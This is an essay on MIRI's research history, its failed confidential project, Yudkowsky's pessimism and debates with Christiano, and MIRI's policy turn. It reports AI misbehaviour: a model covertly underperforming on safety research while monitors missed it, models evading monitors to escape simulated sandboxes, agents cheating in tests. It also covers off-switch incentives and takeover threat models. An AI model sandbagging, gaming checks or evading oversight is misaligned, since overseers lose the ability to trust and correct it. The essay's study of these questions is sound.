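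Each year, MIRI also rated its own largest public result in each area from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). The scores for 2015 and 2016 come from MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), and the later ones from its *2017 in review* (2018) and *2018 in review* (2019).

| Problem | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical uncertainty and models of the world | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
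| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Trusting a successor | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Tolerating errors | 1 | 1 | No separate score | No separate score |
| Specifying values | 1 | 2 | No separate score | No separate score |

MIRI did best on the purely mathematical problems and worst on human mistakes and human values, which it would also have to deal with to align an AI. The fall after 2016 is harder to interpret because MIRI was by then keeping much of its research private.

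### The machine-learning agenda

In May 2016 MIRI announced that half its team would start work on aligning advanced machine-learning systems. The agenda, which Jessica Taylor led, listed eight problems. One was how to give an AI a goal about the world instead of about its own reward signal. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera shows no dirt could earn the reward by covering the camera.

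In *2016 in review* (March 2017), MIRI was very positive about agent foundations but unsure whether the new problems were tractable. Its *July 2017 Newsletter* reported that Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire had left and that four other full-time researchers had joined. MIRI put little work into the agenda after that.

In *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, Taylor wrote that she thought the agenda ended mainly because its problems were very difficult, although the dates alone make it look as if it ended because its staff left. She had chosen the problems because they seemed important and might be solvable, but she had no strong idea of how to solve them. It was often unclear what a mathematician would need to prove, whereas in agent foundations a mathematician could usually recognize a good solution. Taylor had also spent most of her time on other things, including logical induction,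 and she admitted that this made the official story "somewhat misleading".

Her account is credible because it does not flatter her. It suggests that the work had stalled before anyone left, so the departures explain the timing of MIRI's decision to cut the agenda back better than the reason for it. But MIRI never seriously tried the agenda. Its leader mostly worked on something else and preferred theory to experiments, and these problems turned out to be badly suited to pure theory. MIRI had good evidence that its usual methods did not work on them, but not that the problems were hopeless. It had not said what result, or how many months of work, would settle that question. Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and Olah drew a different conclusion and helped write a 2016 paper that proposed experiments on similar problems in existing systems.

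### An alternative to gradient descent

MIRI's new main project was more ambitious. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, which contains a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The training program measures the network's error, works out how a small change in each weight would affect it, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a weight *w* and an error *L*, one step is

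*w* → *w* − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*w*),

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. After a great many steps the network may work very well, but nobody has chosen how it works, and it is hard to find out.

Soares compared training an AGI with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who enjoy ice cream and use birth control. He feared that training could likewise produce an AGI whose goals differed from the ones it was trained for. MIRI therefore wanted "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that people could understand from the start. The new method had to work on as wide a range of problems as gradient descent, but it did not have to be faster. The ideas came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and the team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with close links to mathematical logic.

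In April 2017 MIRI said it would keep the details of the new work private until at least late that year. In November 2018 it announced that most of its research was now "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody decided to release them.

MIRI's main worry was that a better understanding of optimization might help other people build dangerous AI. Soares explained this with two examples. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower limit for every number. It shows how large an error could be but doesn't make a computer faster, so publishing a discovery like that would be safe. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make.

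Another of his reasons was that researchers had been holding back from ideas whose risks they had not yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Writing for outsiders also took time, and he doubted that outsiders would get much from half-finished ideas. But he expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and he called these drawbacks substantial.

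The argument that publishing is dangerous partly conflicts with MIRI's reason for hurrying. Soares acknowledged that if AGI is close, new theory has little time to influence how other people build it, so publishing is less risky. He answered that MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was and that he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

### A limited AI and a pivotal act

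In its December 2017 fundraiser, MIRI (2017) explained how it thought the research could lead to a good future. It worked backwards from that outcome, roughly as follows.

1. Humanity needs a long, stable period in which to decide what future it wants.
2. Before that, somebody has to end the period in which AGI could destroy the world.
3. This requires some powerful technology. The likeliest way to get it in time is to use a task AGI, which does a small set of science and engineering jobs.
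4. The AGI should have only the abilities those jobs require, because each extra ability makes it harder to align.
5. Its builders need a lead over their competitors, a strong commitment to the common good, and a good understanding of what each part of the system is doing.
6. They therefore have to start from a kind of AI that people can understand.

MIRI intended its own research to help with the last step. People at MIRI used the term "pivotal act" for an action large enough to achieve the second step, although the term does not appear in the fundraiser.

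This was a much smaller target than the AI proposed in 2004, which was to shape the whole future according to what humanity would want on reflection. MIRI does not seem to have announced the change. It was still writing about creating a Friendly AI in 2013, and by April 2017 it was planning to publish explanations of "task-directed AGI", so its target probably changed between those dates. In 2018 Soares confirmed in a footnote that the new research was about the requirements for limited tasks, not for the kind of AI proposed in 2004.

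In 2005, Hibbard had objected that if the Institute's AI shut itself down, someone else could build a dangerous one. The new plan addressed this objection, because a pivotal act was supposed to prevent anyone from doing so. The plan also left the hardest moral questions for later, when people would have more time. But a few people would have to choose an act that affected everyone, without even an AI's estimate of what everyone wanted. MIRI said the builders could be anyone from a small startup to a multinational collaboration, provided they met certain conditions, including "trustworthy command". It did not think any existing project met them all.

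### From hiring to the admission of failure

The engineering work needed more people than agent foundations had. MIRI aimed to hire about ten researchers in two years, most of them software engineers. It added three in 2018, including Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. By December 2019 it had hired eight, and a ninth was due to start in February, which would bring the research team to 20. Spending rose from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to just over $7.4 million in 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

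The results came more slowly than the staff. In its review of 2018, MIRI described steady progress that was much slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of writing software. By December 2019 it was disappointed with the concrete results. In December 2020 MIRI published Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know which of three causes was to blame:

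- MIRI might have carried out the project badly.
- The problem might simply be very hard.
- The theory behind the project might be wrong.

Soares added that the work had been too slow, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some moved to other experiments, and some stayed to see whether they could rescue the project. MIRI had no replacement plan, and its leaders were pessimistic about most of the alternatives other groups had proposed.

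### Whether evidence drove the start and the stop

MIRI had a new reason to change course in 2017, because its staff had come to think that AGI might arrive sooner. This was partly due to DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, which within months had gone from below the level of the weakest professionals to beating the best, with no great new idea behind it that MIRI could see. The prospect of earlier AGI was a good reason to hurry, but not to look for a replacement for gradient descent, because having less time makes it harder to invent one and make it work. MIRI itself concluded that AGI was now more likely to resemble existing machine learning.

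MIRI could answer that an AGI trained by gradient descent would be too hard to understand and align, so there was no point in choosing an easier project. But it had not learned this from AlphaGo. Fallenstein had begun an earlier version of the work in about 2015, and Muehlhauser had said in 2013 that AGI would probably come from a huge improvised mixture of machine learning and other methods. The new project's direction therefore came from older beliefs, and the new evidence mainly made it more urgent.

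Money does not explain why MIRI started the new work, which it announced in April 2017, before the $1.01 million donation it reported in July and before Open Philanthropy's larger grant. The money did help the project grow, and it made secrecy easier. Soares wrote that MIRI had not adopted the secrecy policy years earlier because of its drawbacks, which included harder fundraising. In 2018 he listed three other teams working on alignment, at the University of California, Berkeley, OpenAI and DeepMind. They had also seen AlphaGo, but none made replacing gradient descent its main project.

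MIRI planned to review the work in the autumn of 2017 but did not say what results would lead it to stop. In late 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the research "to die soon", and it continued for another two years.

The decision to stop has better support. MIRI had gained three years of experience since 2017, and its earlier reports had already recorded the slow progress. It also had plenty of money. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million, and MIRI chose not to hold its usual winter fundraiser while its plans were unsettled. If it had wanted to protect its income, it would have had little reason to announce a failure that outsiders could not have detected.

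Working conditions during the pandemic may have affected the timing. Many of the researchers moved to the countryside and lived together in small groups. MIRI thought this had led to faster feedback and more changes of direction, the biggest being the move away from this project. This suggests that the researchers noticed the problem sooner than they otherwise would have, but it gives no reason to think they were wrong about it.

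### What a hidden failure is evidence of

Whether and how other researchers should try again depends on which of Soares's three causes was the right one. If MIRI managed the project badly, another team could try again. If the problem is very hard, a new attempt would need more people or time. If the theory is wrong, nobody should repeat the project. Soares was unsure which it was, and people outside MIRI could not examine the code or the failed attempts to form their own opinion.

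The failure alone should change an outsider's view only a little. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that the approach could work. Even if it could, a team of this size might still fail 80% of the time in under four years. If it could not, the team would always fail. After hearing about the failure, that person should put the chance that the approach could work at

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%.

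The 80% is a guess, and someone who had seen the work could make a much better one. The failure is stronger evidence against giving the same team more money for the same plan, since the people who believed in the plan most had lost confidence in it.

Soares's list of the drawbacks of secrecy included slower progress for other researchers, but not the risk that MIRI would fail and nobody else would learn why. By 2018 MIRI already expected most attempts at this kind of research to fail, so that outcome was likely. Secrecy also made a review like the one in 2016 much harder. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) lists a committee for effective altruism support as the investigator for the next general support grant to MIRI, of $2,652,500 in February 2019.

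### What remains of agent foundations

The public mathematical research continued after the confidential project failed. Garrabrant and Abram Demski had reorganized it in 2018 around "embedded agency", the study of agents that are smaller than the world they live in and made of parts that may have conflicting goals. In 2020 MIRI thought its most interesting public results were Garrabrant's new way of describing the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of how to reason when none of your hypotheses is exactly true.

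The idea that spread furthest concerned conflict between parts of a system. Garrabrant wrote a paper on it with Evan Hubinger, then an intern at MIRI, and three outside collaborators. They examined what happens when training produces a system that pursues a different goal from the one it was trained for. This became a standard topic in alignment research, including among people who work with neural networks and don't use logical induction.

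MIRI's role in the work shrank. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) mentions its "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI's theorists left in 2024. Most of the work has since been done elsewhere.

The old problem of trusting a successor is still partly open. Soares wrote in 2018 that he had solved the original version, but six months later MIRI still described his paper as forthcoming. In March 2025 Demski and colleagues sketched some basic results for agents that weigh outcomes by their probability instead of proving that each action is safe. These agents use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its latest information.

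These results apply most directly to an AI that repeatedly redesigns itself. A task AGI whose basic method of learning never changes might not need them, so MIRI's more limited goal also weakened the case for working on a problem once central to its mathematical work.

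## Why MIRI came to expect failure, and whether language models bear it out

In November 2021, eleven months after announcing that its confidential research had largely failed, MIRI began publishing conversations between its leaders and other AI safety researchers. In them, Yudkowsky said that he expected AI to kill everyone and did not know what to do about it. He repeated this in two 2022 essays, "Death with Dignity" in April and "AGI Ruin" in June.

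MIRI's leaders had been gloomy before. In 2014 the *Financial Times* reported that Soares saw only a 5% chance of programming good enough safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful after the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, where important people in the field seemed cooperative and well informed. He later decided that they had understood less than he had thought, and lowered his estimate.

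### The conversations and the two essays

The chat MIRI published on 11 November took place in early September, between Yudkowsky and a group of mostly anonymous invitees. One asked how he would redirect their research. He answered that he didn't know, and that the situation looked "incredibly grim". Another asked whether frightening the public would help by making dangerous research harder to do. Yudkowsky doubted that a delay of three months or two years would save anyone without a technical solution, and he feared that governments would react by racing to build AGI themselves. He also thought the world would never agree to stop progress in computing, although MIRI would soon ask governments to halt advanced AI.

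In longer debates that autumn, Yudkowsky argued with Christiano, Richard Ngo of OpenAI and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Ngo thought AI might become superhuman at understanding the world before it became good at pursuing goals of its own, so people could use it for alignment research while it was still safe. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), which makes this case, starts from the fact that AI had met several famous challenges, including chess, with much narrower systems than people had expected. Yudkowsky compared Ngo's hope to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. He thought science, alignment research and taking over the world all depend on searching for actions that lead to a chosen result, so an AI that was very good at one would be close to being good at the others.

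On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity die with dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, its dignity in bits is

log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

so each extra bit doubles the odds. One bit raises a 50% chance of survival to 67%, but it raises a 1% chance only to about 2%. Yudkowsky wanted people to value the bit equally in both cases, and so to keep working when success looked very unlikely. He also warned them against plans that depend on a convenient assumption, because people who make one usually go on to make more. A plan that needs three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, has less than a 1% chance of being relevant at all.

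Because of the date, readers asked whether Yudkowsky meant it. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's research communications, replied with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval that only the title and the last answer in the essay were jokes. MIRI had not adopted a strategy of dignity, and its researchers did not have to share their leaders' estimate. When Bensinger surveyed them in 2021, only five replied, and their estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe ranged from 66% to 98%. The essay therefore describes how Yudkowsky saw the future, but it did not change MIRI's work. Bensinger agreed that a proper statement of strategy was overdue.

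Some readers who accepted the estimate disliked the slogan. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) calls it demotivating and suggests an alternative from card games, where "outs" are the cards that could still let a losing player win.

### Four reasons for pessimism

MIRI came to expect failure partly because of its own failures. Besides the confidential project, Yudkowsky (2022) mentions in *AGI Ruin* that MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an AI that would let people switch it off. Suppose an AI picks the actions with the highest expected score. Let *C* be its expected score if it carries on, and *S* its expected score if someone presses the off switch.

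- If *C* is greater than *S*, the AI has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch.
- If *S* is greater than *C*, it has a reason to make them press it.
- If a designer makes the two exactly equal, the AI has no reason to keep the switch in working order.

AGI also seemed closer. Soares put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85%. Fifteen years earlier, he wrote, people had argued that AGI was far off by listing things AI couldn't do, such as recognize images or play Go, and by 2021 it could do nearly all of them. Yudkowsky had expected that an AI would need a complicated design to handle many subjects. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had a fairly simple design, and he called this an unpleasant surprise.

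In the September chat, Yudkowsky also dismissed most other alignment research as "fake or pointless or predictable", saying that researchers chose projects they knew would end in a publishable paper. He made a partial exception for Christiano, who was at least looking for fundamental ideas, though Yudkowsky thought those ideas were all wrong. He respected Olah's work on what happens inside neural networks, but expected it to achieve far too little in time. Several of these programmes were alternatives to Yudkowsky's own, so he was not a neutral judge of them.

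The last reason was that people would have to succeed at the first attempt that mattered. This is the most important of the four, because failed projects and weak proposals are much less alarming if everyone can try again. Yudkowsky wrote that with unlimited retries, people would work out how to align AI within a hundred years. He thought a textbook from a century in the future would let them build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. He had believed since the early 2000s that a mistake could be fatal, so this reason alone can't explain why he became more pessimistic around 2021.

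### The argument in steps

Shah summarized Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Ngo for the Alignment Newsletter (2022). With details Yudkowsky added in *AGI Ruin*, the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. AI can become far more capable than people, and quickly. AlphaZero overtook everything humans knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself. A sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone.
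2. The leading developers can't solve the problem by holding back. Within two years of the first group, perhaps five more could build an equally dangerous AI.
3. Somebody therefore has to use an AGI for a pivotal act that stops the others. Any AI able to do this is dangerous.
4. Nobody can train an AI by letting it make mistakes that kill its trainers. Its good behaviour has to carry over from safe training to dangerous work.
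5. Ability carries over better than good behaviour does. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions, and training corrects them. An AI with the wrong goal can score perfectly in training as long as the goal happens to recommend the right actions there.
6. People can't reliably catch the problem by inspection. They don't understand what goes on inside the AI, and training it against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses.
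7. So the first dangerous AI will probably have the wrong goals, and there won't be a second try.

Yudkowsky would have accepted an AGI that carried out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

The last debate in the series, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), was mostly about the fifth step. Yudkowsky's main evidence for this step is human evolution, the comparison Soares had used to explain why MIRI wanted an alternative to gradient descent. Evolution shows that selecting for one goal can produce minds that pursue a different one. But it is a single case, and people training an AI can look at the result and change the training, which natural selection could not do.

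### Christiano's objections

Christiano answered the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought that powerful AI might arrive soon, that there was a good chance it would deliberately take control away from humanity, and that the world might respond badly even if everyone saw the danger. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about how much people could learn beforehand.

Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right the first time a failure would be fatal, but he thought Yudkowsky had conflated this with the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. They can study deception and other problems in weaker systems and test possible solutions there. Christiano thought the greater difficulty was institutional, since nothing forces a company to solve these problems before it builds something more powerful.

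*AGI Ruin* answers this by arguing that some problems may not appear until an AI is dangerous, since an AI that could not defeat its makers never has to decide whether to try. Researchers can imitate that decision in a harmless test, but Yudkowsky expected the fixes they found there to fail in a much more intelligent system.

Christiano also doubted that AI would go straight from harmless to able to build nanotechnology. He expected less capable AI to speed up all kinds of research first, including alignment research. He thought people could check its ideas, because recognizing a good idea is usually much easier than having one. Yudkowsky thought that any plan powerful enough to save the world would be too complicated for people to check, and that a superintelligence could talk them into accepting a bad one.

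Christiano and Yudkowsky could both be right, but about different levels of AI ability. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggested that they really disagree about how hard it would be to stop at an AI that can do research by itself but is not yet much more capable than people. Christiano's plan has a chance if developers can stop there for a few years, but they will have little time to use what they learn if competition or the technology pushes them past that level in a few months.

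Christiano also did not think MIRI's failures were much evidence that alignment is hard. Few people had worked on the problem, and a group of MIRI's size would also have failed at many problems that larger fields solve routinely. He is right about this. The failed search for an off-switch formula shows that the obvious approaches don't work for one idealized kind of agent, but it may still be possible to train an AI to accept being switched off.

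Karnofsky, who had been arguing with MIRI since 2011, took a middle position in *Success without dignity* (2023). He sketched how developers might get through the first stage, building safe AI of roughly human ability, with far less care than Yudkowsky thought necessary. He admitted that it was easy to name ways this could go wrong.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could discuss everyday moral questions about as sensibly as most people. That October the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this should have made MIRI more hopeful. MIRI had said it would be very hard to write down a function that scores outcomes roughly as humans would. Something close to that function now exists, because a short program can prompt GPT-4 to rate a described outcome, and people can read and test the answers.

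Yudkowsky answered that he had always expected a superintelligence to be good at predicting what people would say, and that the difficulty was getting it to pursue what people value. Another reply from MIRI's side was that a very short program could also telephone a random person and ask what is good, but this wouldn't make a powerful AI act on the answer. Barnett said they had misread him. He had claimed only that MIRI thought it hard to put human values into a form a computer could use, not that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand those values.

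MIRI's older writings support Yudkowsky's account of what he expected AI to understand. In 2001 he was already discussing an AI that fully understood human judgement. In the October 2013 conversation, he argued that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its mistaken values. Bensinger had made the same point a month earlier in a LessWrong essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care".

They also support Barnett's narrower claim. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay about a wish-granting machine, Yudkowsky wrote that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." MIRI's 2014 agenda treated specifying the right objectives as a main challenge, and by its own ratings MIRI made little progress on it. GPT-4 made that part of the problem easier, and MIRI could have said so more readily.

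This hardly affected MIRI's pessimism, though, and with good reason, because GPT-4 had helped with a problem that MIRI had already set aside. By 2022 MIRI no longer wanted the first AGI to have a full set of human values. *AGI Ruin* calls this out of reach on a first attempt and asks only for an AGI that can do one large job without killing everyone.

Barnett's argument would be stronger if an AI's moral judgement could also shape what an AI does. Developers now use language models to grade the behaviour of other models during training, which is a step in that direction. But Yudkowsky also objected that if the grader makes systematic mistakes, an AI trained hard enough to score well will learn to exploit those mistakes.

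### What each side had predicted

In 2021, Yudkowsky asked Ngo to say where his knowledge, and not just his ignorance, implied that alignment should be possible, so that he would be surprised if it wasn't. The request was fair, but Yudkowsky also said that his own model of intelligence ruled out very little, which makes it hard to find an observation that would be strong evidence against his view. The participants did make some forecasts about AI progress, several of them in the discussion of near-term predictions listed in MIRI's index to the series.

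| Forecaster | Forecast | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Making systems like GPT-3 larger would not be enough to reach AGI | Developers also added a great deal of reinforcement learning, so nobody has tested size alone |
| Yudkowsky | Less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AI that destroys the world if someone scales it up | Too early to judge |
| Yudkowsky and Christiano | AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: over 16% (Yudkowsky), under 8% (Christiano) | Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025 |
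| Christiano | About a 70% chance that the world economy doubles in four years before it first doubles in one | Neither has happened |

The Olympiad result is evidence for Yudkowsky's view of the pace of AI. If the forecasts were exactly 16% and 8%, the medals were twice as likely on his view as on Christiano's, so someone who had trusted the two men equally on that question would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. But the forecasts were about capability, and a person could be right about that but wrong about alignment.

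Ngo had asked Yudkowsky whether his view ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said it did not. He thought an AI might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by combining a huge number of shallow patterns, though he wasn't sure this would work. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, the theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it the next month, as Dan Kagan-Kans (November 2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. This is modest evidence for Ngo, who had been more confident than Yudkowsky that mathematical ability could come without dangerous goals. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had already said that he knew of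 no way to save the world with proofs alone.

### How recent models behave

The most worrying recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then compared the model's work on matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was framed as capabilities research and about 10% when it was framed as safety research, without saying that it was holding back. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect this. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

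An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap. *AGI Ruin* warned about this kind of problem, one that tests on a weaker system would not have revealed. The problem also directly threatens Christiano's plan, because he was counting on AI to help with alignment research.

Still, OpenAI found the problem in a working system, measured it and published the result, and nobody died. Christiano had expected this kind of early warning. The drop was also associated with the model's ethical doubts, and some of the tasks were dubious, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. So the model's grasp of ethics does seem to have affected its behaviour, which one would not expect from Bensinger's genie, but it did so in a way that OpenAI had not intended and could not easily see.

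Inspection has had mixed results. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions when researchers told them to escape from weak simulated sandboxes. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted about Olah's research. But the team has made progress in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

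The best case for optimism is that developers seem able to change how their models behave. The security company Gray Swan tested how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra and Fable are among the most capable public models, so greater ability does not always bring more misbehaviour. Something their developers did, or avoided doing, probably explains their low rates.

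But the model with the best score is from the same series as the one that underperformed on safety research, so a low rate of cheating in known scenarios is a poor guarantee against problems nobody has thought to test. Yudkowsky's argument is also about systems that could defeat their makers, and none of these systems has been in a position where it clearly could.

The evidence supports several of his intermediate claims: training produces behaviour nobody intended, new problems appear in more capable models, and monitors miss some of them. It gives much less support to his near-certainty that everyone will die. That outcome also requires the fixes to fail when they matter most, and so far developers have fixed some problems and missed others.

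### Why the pessimism grew when it did

By 2021, the failure of MIRI's project and the rapid progress of AI had given MIRI two new reasons to be more pessimistic. The failure was good evidence that MIRI would not solve alignment, but weak evidence about whether anyone else would. Faster progress was a better reason for pessimism about the whole field, because it left everyone less time.

Karnofsky had made part of the case in 2012, when he warned that even a supposedly Friendly AI would probably cause a catastrophe. MIRI answered at the time that not trying would be worse. A decade later, Yudkowsky also thought that a first attempt at Friendly AI was hopeless, and he no longer believed in any alternative.

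Money doesn't explain the change. MIRI received more in 2021 than in any earlier year, and telling donors that they will probably die anyway is unlikely to raise funds. Exhaustion may have contributed. Yudkowsky wrote in April 2022 that he had burned himself out to some degree while the chance of survival still looked close to 50%, and in June he called himself a tired man with health problems. This could have made him gloomier than the evidence warranted, though he could equally have been tired because the evidence depressed him.

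Ngo, Shah and Christiano had seen the same AI progress and heard Yudkowsky's arguments at length, but remained much less certain than he was. Even the five MIRI researchers in Bensinger's survey disagreed widely, since a 66% chance of catastrophe leaves a one-in-three chance of avoiding it, while 98% leaves one in fifty.

MIRI had not said before 2020 what it would conclude about others' chances if its own project failed. Soares thought MIRI might have carried out the project badly, in which case the failure was no evidence that alignment is too hard for anyone else.

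## The turn to governments and the public, 2023–2026

In February 2023 Yudkowsky went on Bankless, a podcast mostly about cryptocurrency, and said he expected AI to kill everyone. In March he made the same case in *TIME* and called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the long computing jobs that produce the most capable AI systems. He wanted an international agreement to enforce the ban, and he wanted governments to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. The article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing, according to Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter.

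Eighteen months earlier, Yudkowsky had doubted that frightening the public would help. During 2023, MIRI decided that it might help and began to reorganize around that idea.

### The strategy of January 2024

Malo Bourgon, who had just replaced Soares as chief executive, announced MIRI's new strategy in January 2024. MIRI's first priority would be policy work to make the major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. Communications came second, mainly to support the policy work. Research came third, and Bourgon doubted that alignment research could succeed in time without a halt.

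MIRI wanted governments that were not ready for a halt to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, monitoring and technical controls that would let them shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to.

MIRI did not want the halt to be permanent. Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Soares and Yudkowsky thought that humans at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment. They wanted researchers to make humans smarter first, for example by brain emulation, and leave alignment to those smarter humans. Wei Dai had suggested much the same to the Institute twenty years earlier, when it was still trying to build the AI itself.

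### Evidence about AI and evidence about the audience

Bourgon gave several reasons for the change, and only some were about the danger. One was new evidence about how close the danger was. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind ChatGPT, had impressed some staff more than they expected, and these staff now thought it more plausible that someone could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new ideas.

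The reception of the interview and the article showed that people outside the field would listen to the argument and often respond sensibly. A magazine's traffic has no bearing on whether the argument is correct, but MIRI was right to take the reception into account, because a campaign can't work if nobody listens. The risk is that an organization will find its own message more convincing just because the public received it well.

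Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, spoke publicly about the risk in 2023. They and hundreds of others, including the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The opinion of people who know how these systems work is some evidence about the danger, but Bourgon cited it to show that the subject had become respectable. The statement did not ask anyone to stop developing AI, and the company heads who signed it continued developing it.

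In December 2023 Bourgon was one of sixteen people at a United States Senate forum on worst-case risks from AI. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking each guest for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to a doomsday scenario. Bourgon wrote in his statement that existing systems did not threaten humanity's survival and that alignment was probably solvable, though it might take generations. At the start of the year, MIRI had not expected that kind of interest from senators.

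Bourgon called policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" but thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to work. The decision therefore depended on comparing two small chances of success, one for alignment research, which had fallen, and one for policy, which had risen. MIRI knew from twenty years of alignment research how badly it could go, but it had been talking to governments for less than a year, so its estimate for policy was much less reliable. Early attention is also a poor guide to whether countries will sign a treaty.

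### The case for staying with research

MIRI printed a dissent from one of its staff in a footnote to the announcement. The dissenter agreed that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but thought that research was what MIRI did best and should remain a large part of its work. In particular, MIRI could study how to write safety standards that regulators could measure. The dissenter also thought that government science advisers and decision-makers at AI companies needed technical arguments, preferably backed by experiments, more than the public needed philosophical ones. They did not expect much regulation within one to three years.

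A reader objected more harshly that MIRI would probably fail to gain political influence but would succeed in dissuading people from technical research. MIRI's general answer was that alignment research had no realistic chance of finishing in time without a halt, and that MIRI would continue to support some of this research.

That doesn't fully answer the objection. If governments agreed to a halt, the world would need more alignment researchers, and MIRI would have spent years telling talented people that the work was nearly hopeless. Soares and Yudkowsky could reply that today's researchers would not solve the problem anyway, so losing some of them would matter little. Someone who thinks ordinary researchers can make progress, as Christiano does, should be more worried. Nobody seems to have measured whether MIRI's message keeps people out of the field.

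The argument about time depends on how close AGI is. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, most of those who answered expected AGI in under ten years, and the median estimate was nine. The mean was 14.6 years, raised considerably by one answer of 52. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a position statement it has since revised, is compatible with these estimates. In it, MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within the next year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

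### Blunt messages and technical detail

In May 2024 MIRI published its communications strategy, which aimed to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, wrote that ordinary political compromise would weaken any useful law until it no longer worked. MIRI therefore needed policymakers to understand for themselves that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, "including their children".

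Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and save MIRI's credibility for when it mattered. She replied that other organizations were already doing that, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She also thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that a moderate message would never produce a policy as drastic as the one MIRI wanted. MIRI accepted that some people would stop inviting it to meetings.

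MIRI's main intended audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by their advisers, especially those with a background in national security. MIRI also wanted to reach voters, because politicians want to please them, and technical people, because they could hold its arguments to a high standard. It did not expect to persuade a large majority of recognized AI experts and did not think it had to. It left it to others to hold protests and to demonstrate frightening AI abilities, and it hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were limited.

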